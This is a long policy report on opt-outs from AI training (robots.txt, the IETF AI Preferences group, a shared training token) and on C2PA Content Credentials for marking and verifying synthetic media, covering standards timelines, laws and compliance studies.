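Each group of lines starts with the name of the crawler it applies to, or with an asterisk for any crawler that has no group of its own. The newspaper uses the asterisk group to ask crawlers to stay out of its drafts, and the next group to ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay away from the whole site. A crawler follows only the group that matches its name most closely. If the newspaper had closed just its sports pages to GPTBot, GPTBot could have read the drafts, because the asterisk group would not apply to it.

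Koster posted an Internet-Draft in 1996, but it lapsed. Google engineers joined him in posting a new one in 2019, and the IETF published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022. The total lag was 28 years, of which drafting took only about three.

The wait did little harm because both sides benefited from the convention. Search engines needed access to sites, and sites needed the visitors that search engines sent. The file was also simple enough that most programmers read it the same way, so the RFC mainly settled details such as which rule applies when two conflict. It did not make the rules any more binding. RFC 9309 states that they "are not a form of access authorization", and a crawler can still read a page that the file disallows.

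AI training weakened the bargain between sites and crawlers. A search engine sends visitors to the sites it crawls, but a model trained on a newspaper's articles can answer a reader's question without sending the reader to the newspaper. An AI company therefore has less reason than a search engine to keep site owners happy.

### Blocking a crawler and refusing a use

A Disallow line in robots.txt is a request that a crawler not fetch a page. It doesn't affect what a company does with pages it already holds, and companies often use one crawler for several purposes. Googlebot collects pages for Google Search, so a newspaper that blocks Googlebot loses most of its visibility there.

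Google responded in 2023 with Google-Extended, the last name in the newspaper's file. No crawler uses that name. PPC Land explains that Googlebot still fetches the pages, and Google then checks whether the site has refused their use for training future versions of Gemini, its AI model, or for grounding. Grounding means giving a model pages to read while it answers a question.

Each company had its own names for sites to list in robots.txt, and a site could refuse only the ones it knew about. When the EFF, a digital rights group, published opt-out instructions in 2023, it needed only two names, one for OpenAI and one for Google. It didn't use them itself because it considers scraping valuable for research. The list of names has grown since then.

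Some people can't use robots.txt. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI called it an incomplete solution because many creators don't control the websites where their work appears, and others quote and repost it elsewhere. A musician who posts on a social network, for example, depends on that network's robots.txt, a problem Tech Policy Press also describes. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that several groups have responded by putting the opt-out inside the image file, so that it travels with each copy.

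Companies can also decide that some fetches don't count as crawling. PPC Land reported that OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT about it, would follow robots.txt. The change has a reasonable basis, since a person asked for the page, but a publisher who wants readers to visit the site won't see much difference between such a fetch and crawling.

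### The AI Preferences group

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) held a workshop on opt-outs from AI training in September 2024. By then, publishers were using a mix of terms of service, metadata, robots.txt and paywalls to limit the use of their content. The IETF chartered the AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) on 7 January 2025. Measured from June 2020, when OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, a model trained largely on scraped web pages, the response took four years and seven months. Measured from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it took two years and one month.

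The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* charter calls for a vocabulary of preferences, ways to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting ones. It excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training. The group had less than eight months, until the end of August 2025, to send its documents to the steering group. The RFCs in Huitema's sample took about 750 days on average to go from adoption to the IETF-wide last call. At that pace, AIPREF would reach the last call in late January 2027.

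For a while the short timetable looked possible. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reports that a two-day design meeting in July 2025 left two issues in the vocabulary unresolved. Open Future is the think tank whose proposal was the starting point. Minutes from 21 July (IETF, 2025) record an aim to submit in August and "still work to do".

The chairs issued the working group last call in September, and several participants attacked the basic design. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) recounts their argument that AI is "a technique, not a purpose". Translation tools, screen readers and search engines all use AI, so a newspaper that refused AI would be refusing all of these, much like telling programmers which programming language to avoid. On 23 September the IETF moved the deadline to August 2026.

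The group then rewrote its categories, and rewrote them again.

| Version | Categories |
|---|---|
| Before the failed last call | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search |
| October 2025, after a meeting in Zürich | Foundation model production, AI output, search |
| September 2026 | AI training, AI use, search |

In Zürich the group moved from categories based on what goes into a system to categories based on what comes out, according to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025). That approach did not last. Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, told a 25-minute IETF session in March 2026 that "AI output" had seemed promising but had since drawn criticism, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). The group had removed many of the contentious terms and was trying to finish a "Minimum Viable Product". Nottingham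 also complained that the group made progress at its meetings but hardly any between them.

The group met in person at the end of August 2026, as its second deadline passed. A version of the vocabulary from September, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, still carries a warning in capitals that its contents do not reflect consensus. It defines three uses:

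- AI training means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model, one that produces text, images or other media.
- AI use means giving content to such a model as input, unless the user supplied the content directly.
- Search means using content in a service whose main purpose is to send people to it. Results must link to the source and may show excerpts, but not summaries.

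A companion draft puts these preferences into robots.txt with a new line. The IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) also lets a server send the same text along with each page. If the newspaper wanted to appear in search results but refused the other two uses, it would write:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

If a site leaves out a category, its preference for that category is unknown, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should then do. If two statements conflict, the refusal applies, though a contract can override it. The contract exception matters to publishers who license their articles to some AI companies and want to refuse the rest. Following these preferences is optional under the draft, as it was with Do Not Track.

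### Why search was the sticking point

Search engines use AI at almost every stage, including to rank pages and interpret queries. Search companies told the group that they train models as well as use them, according to the IETF's summary of a November 2025 session. If the newspaper refused AI training and Google took that literally, Google might have to drop it from search results. Some participants feared this outcome and saw an imbalance of power, because few publishers could do without Google search.

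The September draft gives search priority over the other categories. With the line above, Google could still train a ranking model on the newspaper's articles if it used the model only for search as the draft defines it. An AI-written summary at the top of the results page would fall outside that definition, so the newspaper's refusal of AI use would cover it.

This is a sensible compromise, but it moves the dispute to AI use, where the commercial stakes are now higher. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that by early November the group had nearly settled the definition of training and provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search, but that debate over AI use was still contentious. Alissa Cooper chaired the IETF until 2021 and now directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre.

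Other bodies introduced their own methods in the meantime. In 2025 Cloudflare launched a robots.txt line called Content-Signal, with separate settings for search, AI training and "ai-input", which resembles AI use. Cloudflare adds the line to the robots.txt files it manages for customers, which covered about 3.8 million domains at launch. By the end of 2025 there were enough competing methods for Paul Keller, one of the vocabulary's two editors, to survey them for Open Future in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (2026).

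### The shared signal

Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a ten-page Internet-Draft on 30 October 2026. It would let the newspaper refuse training everywhere except in its press section by adding one group:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

Kelley calls the name in the first line a "policy token". Like Google-Extended, it is not the name of any crawler, but it applies to every company that chooses to read it.

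1. The company's crawler fetches robots.txt as it always has.
2. The company looks for a group with the token's name. If there is none, the site has stated no preference. The asterisk group doesn't count.
3. Before it trains on a page, it compares the page's address with the group's rules, and the longest match wins. An article at /news/budget matches only the first rule, so the newspaper has refused. A notice at /press/launch matches both, and the longer rule allows it.

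In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley writes that the draft adds "no new directive names and no new grammar" to robots.txt. This is its main advantage over the working group's Content-Usage line. Google's software discards robots.txt lines it doesn't recognise, so it would need an update to read Content-Usage, but it already accepts groups with unfamiliar names. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that the token does not stop a crawler from fetching pages, which site owners may miss. A site that wants to save bandwidth still has to block crawlers by name or filter them out.

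The companies announced their support on the same day, but with different dates and different readings of the same line.

| Company | When it will honour the signal | What a refusal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training; a separate setting covers grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training and grounding, unless the site has its own Google-Extended group |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training of its generative models; existing GPTBot rules continue |
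| Anthropic | No date | Not yet announced |

The dates come from *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Kelley wrote to the working group's mailing list that Anthropic had already started building support. Sasson counts only three companies as committed, because Anthropic had made no announcement of its own. Google's *Changelog* (2026) for its crawler documentation also describes an intention rather than a working feature.

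Google's interpretation is the most awkward for publishers. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training while allowing grounding, so a newspaper that opts out of training will also disappear from the sources that the Gemini app consults. It can avoid that by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but doing so also allows training.

Microsoft's settings are finer, but switching to them carries a risk. Publishers have used two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to limit how Microsoft's AI uses their pages, and Microsoft will stop treating these as AI preferences on 1 March 2027. Temporary grounding settings for sites that rely on the old tags open on 15 December 2026 and expire on 30 September 2027 (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*). Once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores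 the old tags across the whole site, so a publisher who tests the new settings on a few pages could remove the protection from all the others.

### The companies' case and Cooper's criticism

The companies' main argument is convenience. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says that operators had to identify each crawler and keep separate rules for every provider, and it invites other AI companies to join. Google and Microsoft gave nearly the same reason. The shared signal is an improvement for small sites, which rarely have anyone to keep track of new crawlers. The four companies also chose the part of the working group's vocabulary that the group had come closest to settling, the definition of training, which Kelley's draft borrows. If that definition changes, they can easily revise the signal, which is the kind of flexibility Collingridge would have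 advised.

Cooper's criticism is partly that this draft has no special standing at the IETF, which receives more than a thousand individual drafts each year. The working group had already adopted two drafts, including one with a similar mechanism for robots.txt. Because the four companies include the largest providers of search and AI, their method may become the de facto standard whatever the IETF produces. Cooper also notes that OpenAI had contributed little to the working group, although it claimed in its announcement to be strengthening its "continued participation".

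The more serious complaint is that the draft doesn't define search, though it could have borrowed the working group's definition as it did for training. Google and Microsoft control nearly all of the web search market, and a site owner could then have told both in a few lines that the site wanted to be in search but not in training data. Cooper adds that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. A publisher that loses readers to AI-written answers gains little from refusing training alone.

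I think Cooper is right about the omission, though it doesn't prove bad faith. The definition of search was only provisional in October, and Google already lets sites refuse training without affecting their search listings. But the announcement probably weakens the publishers' position in the working group. They wanted terms on both training and AI use, and the companies have now granted only the one they lose less by granting. Google, for one, needs an agreement less than it did in September.

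It is unclear whether the working group took up Kelley's draft when the IETF met in November. Cooper wrote on 4 November that the group had not yet considered it and might adopt it, fold it into the existing attachment draft, or do neither. If adoption took the average time in Huitema's sample, it would come in July 2027, five months after Microsoft starts honouring the signal. By then, any change the group wanted would have to be small enough for four companies and every site using the token to accept.

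### What the signal leaves out

A company learns of a site's refusal when it reads the file. In its announcement, OpenAI makes no promise about pages it collected earlier or models it has already trained. The working group has considered asking developers to pass on preferences with any model they distribute, but it has not decided whether to keep that text.

The agreement also doesn't cover most crawlers. The four companies are the largest AI providers, but many others collect training data and may ignore the token. Meta is not among the four, and its new commercial terms, also dated 30 October, give it the right to crawl and train on the website of any business that uses its products, according to the outlet that published Sasson's report.

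AI answers in search need separate controls. A publisher that wants to refuse particular uses at Google and Microsoft will have to choose among these from early 2027:

| Use to refuse | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shared token or Google-Extended | Shared token or page setting |
| Grounding in a chatbot's answers | Google-Extended, which also refuses training | Grounding setting |
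| AI summaries in search | Setting in Search Console | Grounding setting |
| Listing in search results | Block Googlebot | Block Bingbot |

Google created its Search Console setting partly because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required it. PPC Land reported that the CMA imposed the binding requirement in June 2026 and that Google launched the setting in test form that month. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* presents the setting as a response to both publishers and regulators. According to PPC Land, using it does not change a site's ranking in ordinary search results or affect training.

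Publishers doubted that they could safely use Google's opt-out. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that the ruling gave Google nine months to make the changes and left publishers asking how much it protected them when readers often don't click through. If a newspaper withdraws from AI summaries and its rivals stay, readers will still get a summary written from the rivals' articles, which no standard for expressing preferences can prevent.

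### The law in Europe

The EU gave opt-outs legal force before there was a standard way to make them. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which includes collecting training data, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For content on the web, the reservation has to be machine-readable, but the directive doesn't name a format.

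Courts have had to decide which opt-outs count. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against the publisher DPG Media in a case about a news-monitoring service, partly because DPG's robots.txt had refused only certain named AI crawlers. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court found that a photo agency's ban, written in ordinary language in its terms of use, had not been machine-readable in 2021, when the copying took place. A token that applies to all training, whoever runs the crawler, would have helped the publisher in Amsterdam.

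The AI Act builds on the directive by requiring makers of general-purpose models, since August 2025, to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to following both robots.txt, as specified in RFC 9309, and other machine-readable methods that standards bodies have adopted or rights holders widely use. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

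A publisher could argue that the shared signal already falls under that promise, because a group with a policy token is a valid RFC 9309 group. A company could answer that RFC 9309 covers crawling, not later uses. That answer would be weaker against the working group's vocabulary if it became an RFC, since adoption by a standards body is enough under the code. Like Global Privacy Control, AIPREF's work therefore has a law to back it. This also helps to explain why the companies took part. Cooper says writing the code helped to prompt the IETF's work.

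Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that the signal is voluntary outside Europe, so publishers there depend on companies to honour it. Keller and Thomson wrote their vocabulary for use both in Europe and elsewhere. It leaves exceptions to copyright untouched, so a company that believes the law lets it train without permission can read the signal without giving up that position.

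### Do crawlers obey?

The best evidence on robots.txt comes from a university experiment reported in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025). Taein Kim and colleagues changed the file on their institution's websites in controlled steps and tracked 130 self-declared bots, and many anonymous ones, over 40 days. Bots obeyed less often as the instructions became stricter. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

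TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that 13.26% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit benefits if publishers think robots.txt is useless, and its customers are sites that bots want to read. Some of the increase may come from fetches triggered by users, which AI companies don't regard as crawling. Even so, a fourfold rise in six months is hard to explain by this difference in definition alone.

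Both studies probably overstate compliance in one respect, because a scraper posing as an ordinary browser doesn't show up as a bot. They provide little evidence about the four companies' training crawlers. GPTBot and Googlebot are named, documented and easy for a site to check, so their owners would risk embarrassment by ignoring a refusal.

It will be much harder to test whether companies obey the shared signal. A company that honours it may still fetch every page, so a site's records will look the same whether or not the company trains on the pages. A test would need access to the company's training data, and AIPREF's charter rules out work on auditing. The AI Act requires model makers to publish a summary of their training data that includes the main domains they scraped. That summary might expose a company that trained on a large newspaper after the newspaper refused, but a small site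 would probably never appear in it.

### How many sites refuse

Refusals rose quickly once companies offered a way to make them. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined 14,000 web domains used in major training collections. In a single year, robots.txt restrictions closed off about 5% of the text in C4, one widely used collection, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, so far more of the text was restricted in legal language than in a form that a crawler could read.

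News sites are the most likely to block AI crawlers. By the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers and 24% were blocking Google's AI crawler, Google-Extended, according to the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Many publishers may have hesitated to block Google's crawler because they worried about their search rankings, although blocking Google-Extended doesn't affect them.

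Individual creators opt out of AI training much less often than they would like to. *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, by Enze Liu and colleagues, surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools such as robots.txt, but many artists didn't know about the file or couldn't edit it on the services that hosted their work. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* argues that even people who learn of an opt-out put off using it because they have more pressing things to do. Its conclusion that opt-outs will always have low take-up is too strong for large publishers but about right for everyone else.

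The shared signal starts with no adoption because, as Kelley notes, no robots.txt file written before the draft states a preference under it, even if it blocks every known AI crawler. Suppliers could change this quickly by adding the group for their customers. Cloudflare already edits robots.txt for millions of domains, although it has its own signal to promote.

### Is training on scraped content entrenched?

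Training on scraped content meets the first test of entrenchment because nearly every leading model was trained on pages that companies collected without asking. It meets the second because the main AI products of all four companies depend on such models. Results on the third test, a refusal to change, are mixed.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to stop training on pages whose owners opt out through a shared signal, but not to ask permission first. On the day it backed the signal, OpenAI published a post called *Fair use benefits everyone*, referring to the American legal doctrine that AI companies cite to justify training without permission. Training without asking is therefore entrenched, but at least among these four companies it does not extend to pages whose owners have explicitly objected.

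The AI companies give up little by accepting this signal, because it leaves refusal as the exception and, as with cookies, few people change a default. Most sites will probably never write the group, and the companies keep whatever they gathered from a site before it did. A standard that asked for consent in advance would very likely meet the same resistance as RFC 2109.

How sites can refuse to have their pages used in AI answers is less settled. Google and Microsoft have built different controls, publishers are still working out what they lose by using them, and a regulator has already made Google change its product. No method dominates yet, so the working group could still influence which controls companies offer. But the products are spreading fast, and after almost two years the group has not agreed on a name for the use that sites would be refusing.

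## Content provenance: C2PA and Content Credentials

Content provenance concerns how a viewer can tell AI-generated pictures, sound and video from recordings of real events. The main effort comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry consortium that writes the specification for Content Credentials, signed records of where a file came from and how people have edited it. C2PA published its first specification in January 2022, months before AI image generators became popular. Some cameras, editing programs and AI generators now attach these records, but social networks often remove them when a user uploads a file.

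### One photograph, from camera to social network

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials, then posts it online.

1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as its own model, the time, and that its sensor captured the image. C2PA calls each of these an assertion.
2. The camera calculates a hash, a short number that depends on the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. This is a "hard binding", because it ties the record to exactly this file.
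3. The camera signs the assertions and the hash with a private key. It adds a certificate, in which an approved issuer vouches for whoever holds that key. The signed package is a manifest, and the camera saves it inside the image file.
4. The photographer crops the picture in an editing program. The old hash no longer matches, so the program writes a second manifest that lists the crop and contains a new hash. It signs this with its own certificate and keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history.
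5. The photographer uploads the picture, and the social network makes a smaller copy to save space. If its software leaves out the manifests, the history is gone. If it copies them unchanged, the hash doesn't match the smaller picture. To preserve the history, the network has to check the manifests before resizing and then add one of its own.
6. If the manifests survive, a viewer can open the picture in a validator. This program recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the certificate issuers on a list of trusted ones.

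C2PA certificates use X.509, the OSI-era format that websites also rely on. As with signed caller ID, a valid signature shows who vouched for the record, but it doesn't prove that the pictured scene is real. Someone could photograph a fake picture on a screen, and the manifest would still accurately describe a photograph.

C2PA's security guidance says that the design "does not offer any protection against the complete removal" of manifests. Once the network has removed the flood picture's manifests, a viewer can't tell whether it ever had any.

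An invisible watermark is harder to lose than a manifest because it is part of the picture. Software changes many pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find, often even after someone has resized the picture or taken a screenshot of it. The pattern holds much less information than a manifest, perhaps only an ID number. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, recommends combining the two, so that a validator can use the watermark's ID to find a stored copy of a lost manifest. However, if anyone can use the detector, a forger can alter a picture repeatedly until the detector no longer finds the pattern.

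### An early specification and a stalled ISO standard

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. They combined two existing projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, in which the BBC and Microsoft worked on authenticating news. According to C2PA's news archive, the coalition released a draft that September and its first full specification in January 2022. Microsoft's researchers had first designed a system to certify authentic media, and the coalition later extended it to label AI output.

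The lag depends on what one counts as the start of the problem. One possible start is late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting videos in which software had swapped one person's face for another's. Another is 2022, when image generators reached the general public. A reasonable date for that is July, when Midjourney opened its service to everyone.

| Event | From the first deepfakes (November 2017) | From public image generators (July 2022) |
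|---|---|---|
| C2PA forms, February 2021 | 3 years 3 months | 1 year 5 months before |
| First C2PA specification, January 2022 | 4 years 2 months | 6 months before |
| ISO project starts, October 2024 | 6 years 11 months | 2 years 3 months |
| No ISO standard yet, December 2026 | More than 9 years | More than 4 years |

C2PA is a consortium, not a formal standards body, so the response lag here ends at the start of ISO's project. That project began nearly seven years after the first deepfakes and a little over two years after the public generators. The consortium was ahead of the generators and wrote its first specification in only 11 months. It has revised the text many times since. Version 2.3 is dated 5 January 2026, and version 2.4 followed in April.

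ISO should have been quick, because C2PA used the fast track for texts written elsewhere. In slides for a W3C audience in August 2024, C2PA (2024) reported that it had sent its specification to the ISO committee responsible for document formats. The project officially began on 28 October 2024, according to *Authenticity of information*, a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. ISO issued the text as a Draft International Standard, ISO/DIS 22144, in January 2025.

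Under the fast track, a positive vote would have sent the draft to publication. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* records that the association of information scientists voted "No" in March 2025. The association accepted the technical details and made a minor complaint, asking the committee to correct outdated references to other standards. The PDF Association's *Current ISO work related to PDF* listed the draft as "On Hold" on 28 October 2026. DIN's entry now gives it a committee draft number, which would put it a stage further back than in January 2025. ISO had therefore almost certainly not published the standard by early December 2026.

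The text under ballot came from around version 2.1 of the specification. C2PA has revised it at least three times since, which may be one reason for the hold. If ISO's ordinary 36-month limit applies, the project has until October 2027 to reach the approval stage, or a year longer with an extension.

People sometimes confuse this project with JPEG Trust (ISO/IEC 21617), a separate ISO standard. The JPEG committee wrote it, and ISO published the first part in January 2025. JPEG Trust uses the same kind of signed manifest and adds "trust profiles", which let an organization such as a newspaper or an insurer set its own rules for judging a file. The draft second edition, ISO (2025), lists C2PA's specification among the documents it depends on. ISO has thus published a standard closely related to Content Credentials while the text for Content Credentials itself is on hold. Another part of JPEG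 Trust, on watermarking, reached the committee draft stage in January 2026, according to JPEG (2026).

### Cameras and AI generators

Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony and Nikon followed, and Google added Content Credentials to a phone, the Pixel 10 Pro. Phones matter most because people take far more pictures with them than with cameras. PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026) describes Apple as engaging with authenticity efforts, which is well short of having iPhones sign every photograph.

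AI generators have moved further, since one company can mark every file its service produces. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that OpenAI attaches manifests and uses SynthID, Google's family of watermarks. But when OpenAI launched its Sora video app in 2025, the version for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible mark. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that saving a Sora video with an ordinary right-click produced a copy without credentials.

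Finding the marks is difficult too. The publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers in August 2026 for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image made with the company's own tool.

### Platforms and viewers

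The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) tested whether credentials survive an upload. The reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried a manifest naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube added a disclosure, the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see. The test used a single clip. Meta and Pinterest had promised to label only images, but TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to label video.

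Indicator, which investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that month. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or about a third. TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

The audit that Indicator repeated in March 2026 used more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

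| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. Those three can therefore recognise a properly marked file, and generators that mark files badly are partly to blame for missing labels. Meta, for example, did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai service, although it had been on C2PA's steering committee since September 2024.

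Indicator counted labels, while The Washington Post checked whether the manifest survived. A platform can read a manifest, show a label and still discard the manifest, so the next person to download the file doesn't get it. Some platforms don't show the label either. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes.

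TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, and its systems have labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. That total doesn't show what share of AI videos TikTok misses.

There is far less evidence about viewers. C2PA (2026) counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials, but this doesn't show how many people have ever opened a record. Research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage found that a label does inform people that a video is fake, so labels are probably worth having when viewers can see them. The UK government was trialling credentials on some of its own material in October 2026, but credentials help only people who see the record on the platform where they see the picture, or who check it elsewhere.

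### Laws on marking synthetic media

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and visible labels on deepfakes. The grace period for generators already on the market ended on 2 December. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine for companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to help show that they comply, though it isn't a harmonised standard. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the code's section for providers, and those signatories also agreed to offer a detector.

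California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day in August. It covers generative AI systems that have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Their makers must offer a free detector that shows whether the system created or altered a file. Indicator used California's threshold to choose its 13 providers, so the seven without a detector appeared to be breaking the law already.

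Neither the EU's marking duty nor California's detector rule stops a social network from deleting the marks. A California amendment signed in October 2025 forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance information and requires them to make it "conspicuously available" to users. As passed, these duties begin on 1 January 2027. (The Washington Post's article implies 2026, which is when the duties on AI companies began.) The amendment protects data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards-setting body. Platforms could dispute whether a consortium counts as one. Publication by ISO would settle the question, so this uncertainty is the clearest practical harm from the delay to ISO 22144.

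### Privacy

A record of who made a file can expose someone who needs to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from WITNESS. A documentary maker wants to secretly pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to investigative reporters. She edits with software that adds Content Credentials because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software writes those details into the manifest, the footage could identify her, even though she never used AI. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules but objects to how companies might carry them out.

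C2PA's own *Initial Adoption Assessment* warns about governments that force journalists to register their identity and use that requirement to suppress dissent. The coalition responds that credentials are opt-in and that toolmakers should let creators control what goes into the record. It has also stopped specifying how a record must express a person's identity.

These answers are adequate for a hobbyist but weaker for the film-maker, who can't opt out without losing her distributors. Much depends on what each program records by default. A program that signs with its developer's certificate and leaves out the user's name would give viewers most of the benefit at little risk to her.

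### False trust

The most serious technical criticism comes from Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, who analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4. They conclude that the design fails to meet its own security claims and that nobody should rely on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They demonstrated several faults:

- **Revoked certificates.** Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later Adobe's validator still accepted the signature. Another validator rejected it, and neither mentioned the revocation.
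- **Altered locations.** The Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's location out of the hash, so that people can remove it for privacy. The researchers changed the location, and the validator displayed the false one without a warning.
- **Replaced times.** The signature doesn't cover the separate timestamp that shows when somebody signed the file, so an attacker can swap in another.
- **Expired records.** A picture from an Arizona government trial passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

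Two of these faults stem from privacy concerns. The specification makes revocation checks optional because an online check can reveal to the certificate's issuer what someone is viewing. The researchers propose that validators instead download a whole list of revoked certificates, which reveals much less. They also suggest extra signatures to protect a location while still allowing its removal.

Krawetz created SEAL, a rival way to sign media, so he has an interest in C2PA's failure. But the team published examples that others can check, and the Nikon case alone shows that a forger could obtain a valid signature and benefit from it for months. Young and colleagues, whose company co-founded C2PA, also conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't support high-confidence results. They want cameras to keep their keys in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware.

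C2PA has responded partly through revisions. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes the researchers suggested, and C2PA's conformance programme now defines security levels for certificates, so that a validator can treat a well-protected camera differently from a poorly protected one. According to the researchers, version 2.4 resolved none of their remaining concerns. The conformance programme also relies largely on what manufacturers report about their own products.

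Valid credentials can also mislead. Someone could use an AI tool to retouch one corner of a genuine protest photograph, and a platform that reads the new manifest might label the whole picture as AI-generated. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack and want validators to show where in the picture each edit was made. C2PA's July 2026 guide helps a little, since a manifest can attach the AI marker to a single editing step, but that protection is lost if the platform reduces the history to one label.

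### Missing credentials

Most genuine pictures have no credentials, and anyone can easily remove credentials from a fake. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) concludes that a missing record leaves a file's origin unresolved. But if news agencies start signing their photographs, viewers may come to distrust an unsigned video from a witness with an old phone. C2PA's assessment lists this risk, noting that credentials could favour professional media over people whom audiences already tend to disbelieve.

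The coalition's technical answer is the watermark that leads back to a stored manifest. This works for files that had a record and lost it. It can't help the witness, whose phone never made one, or mark a fake from a generator whose maker or user chose not to cooperate. Young and colleagues recommend that public validators display only high-confidence results, and they call for research and public education so that people don't dismiss authentic media for lacking a record. The advice is sensible, but a missing label will probably still mean different things to different viewers.

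### How entrenched unlabelled media is

Synthetic media without a usable label probably meets the test of dominance. Nobody has counted all of it, but in March 2026 LinkedIn and Pinterest failed to label a third of Indicator's files, and Instagram failed to label six in seven. Those files came from companies that had promised to mark their output, so media from other tools is probably labelled even less often. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) describes an unlabelled TikTok video with an imitation of President Trump's voice that more than three million people watched within days.

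The evidence on revenue is weaker. Large generators have added marks without any visible loss of business. Meta has required AI disclosure on Facebook and Instagram ads since June 2026, and undisclosed AI content is now a leading reason for rejecting an ad. Individual creators have more to lose because platforms have begun to demote AI-generated posts, which gives people who make a living from such posts a reason to remove the marks.

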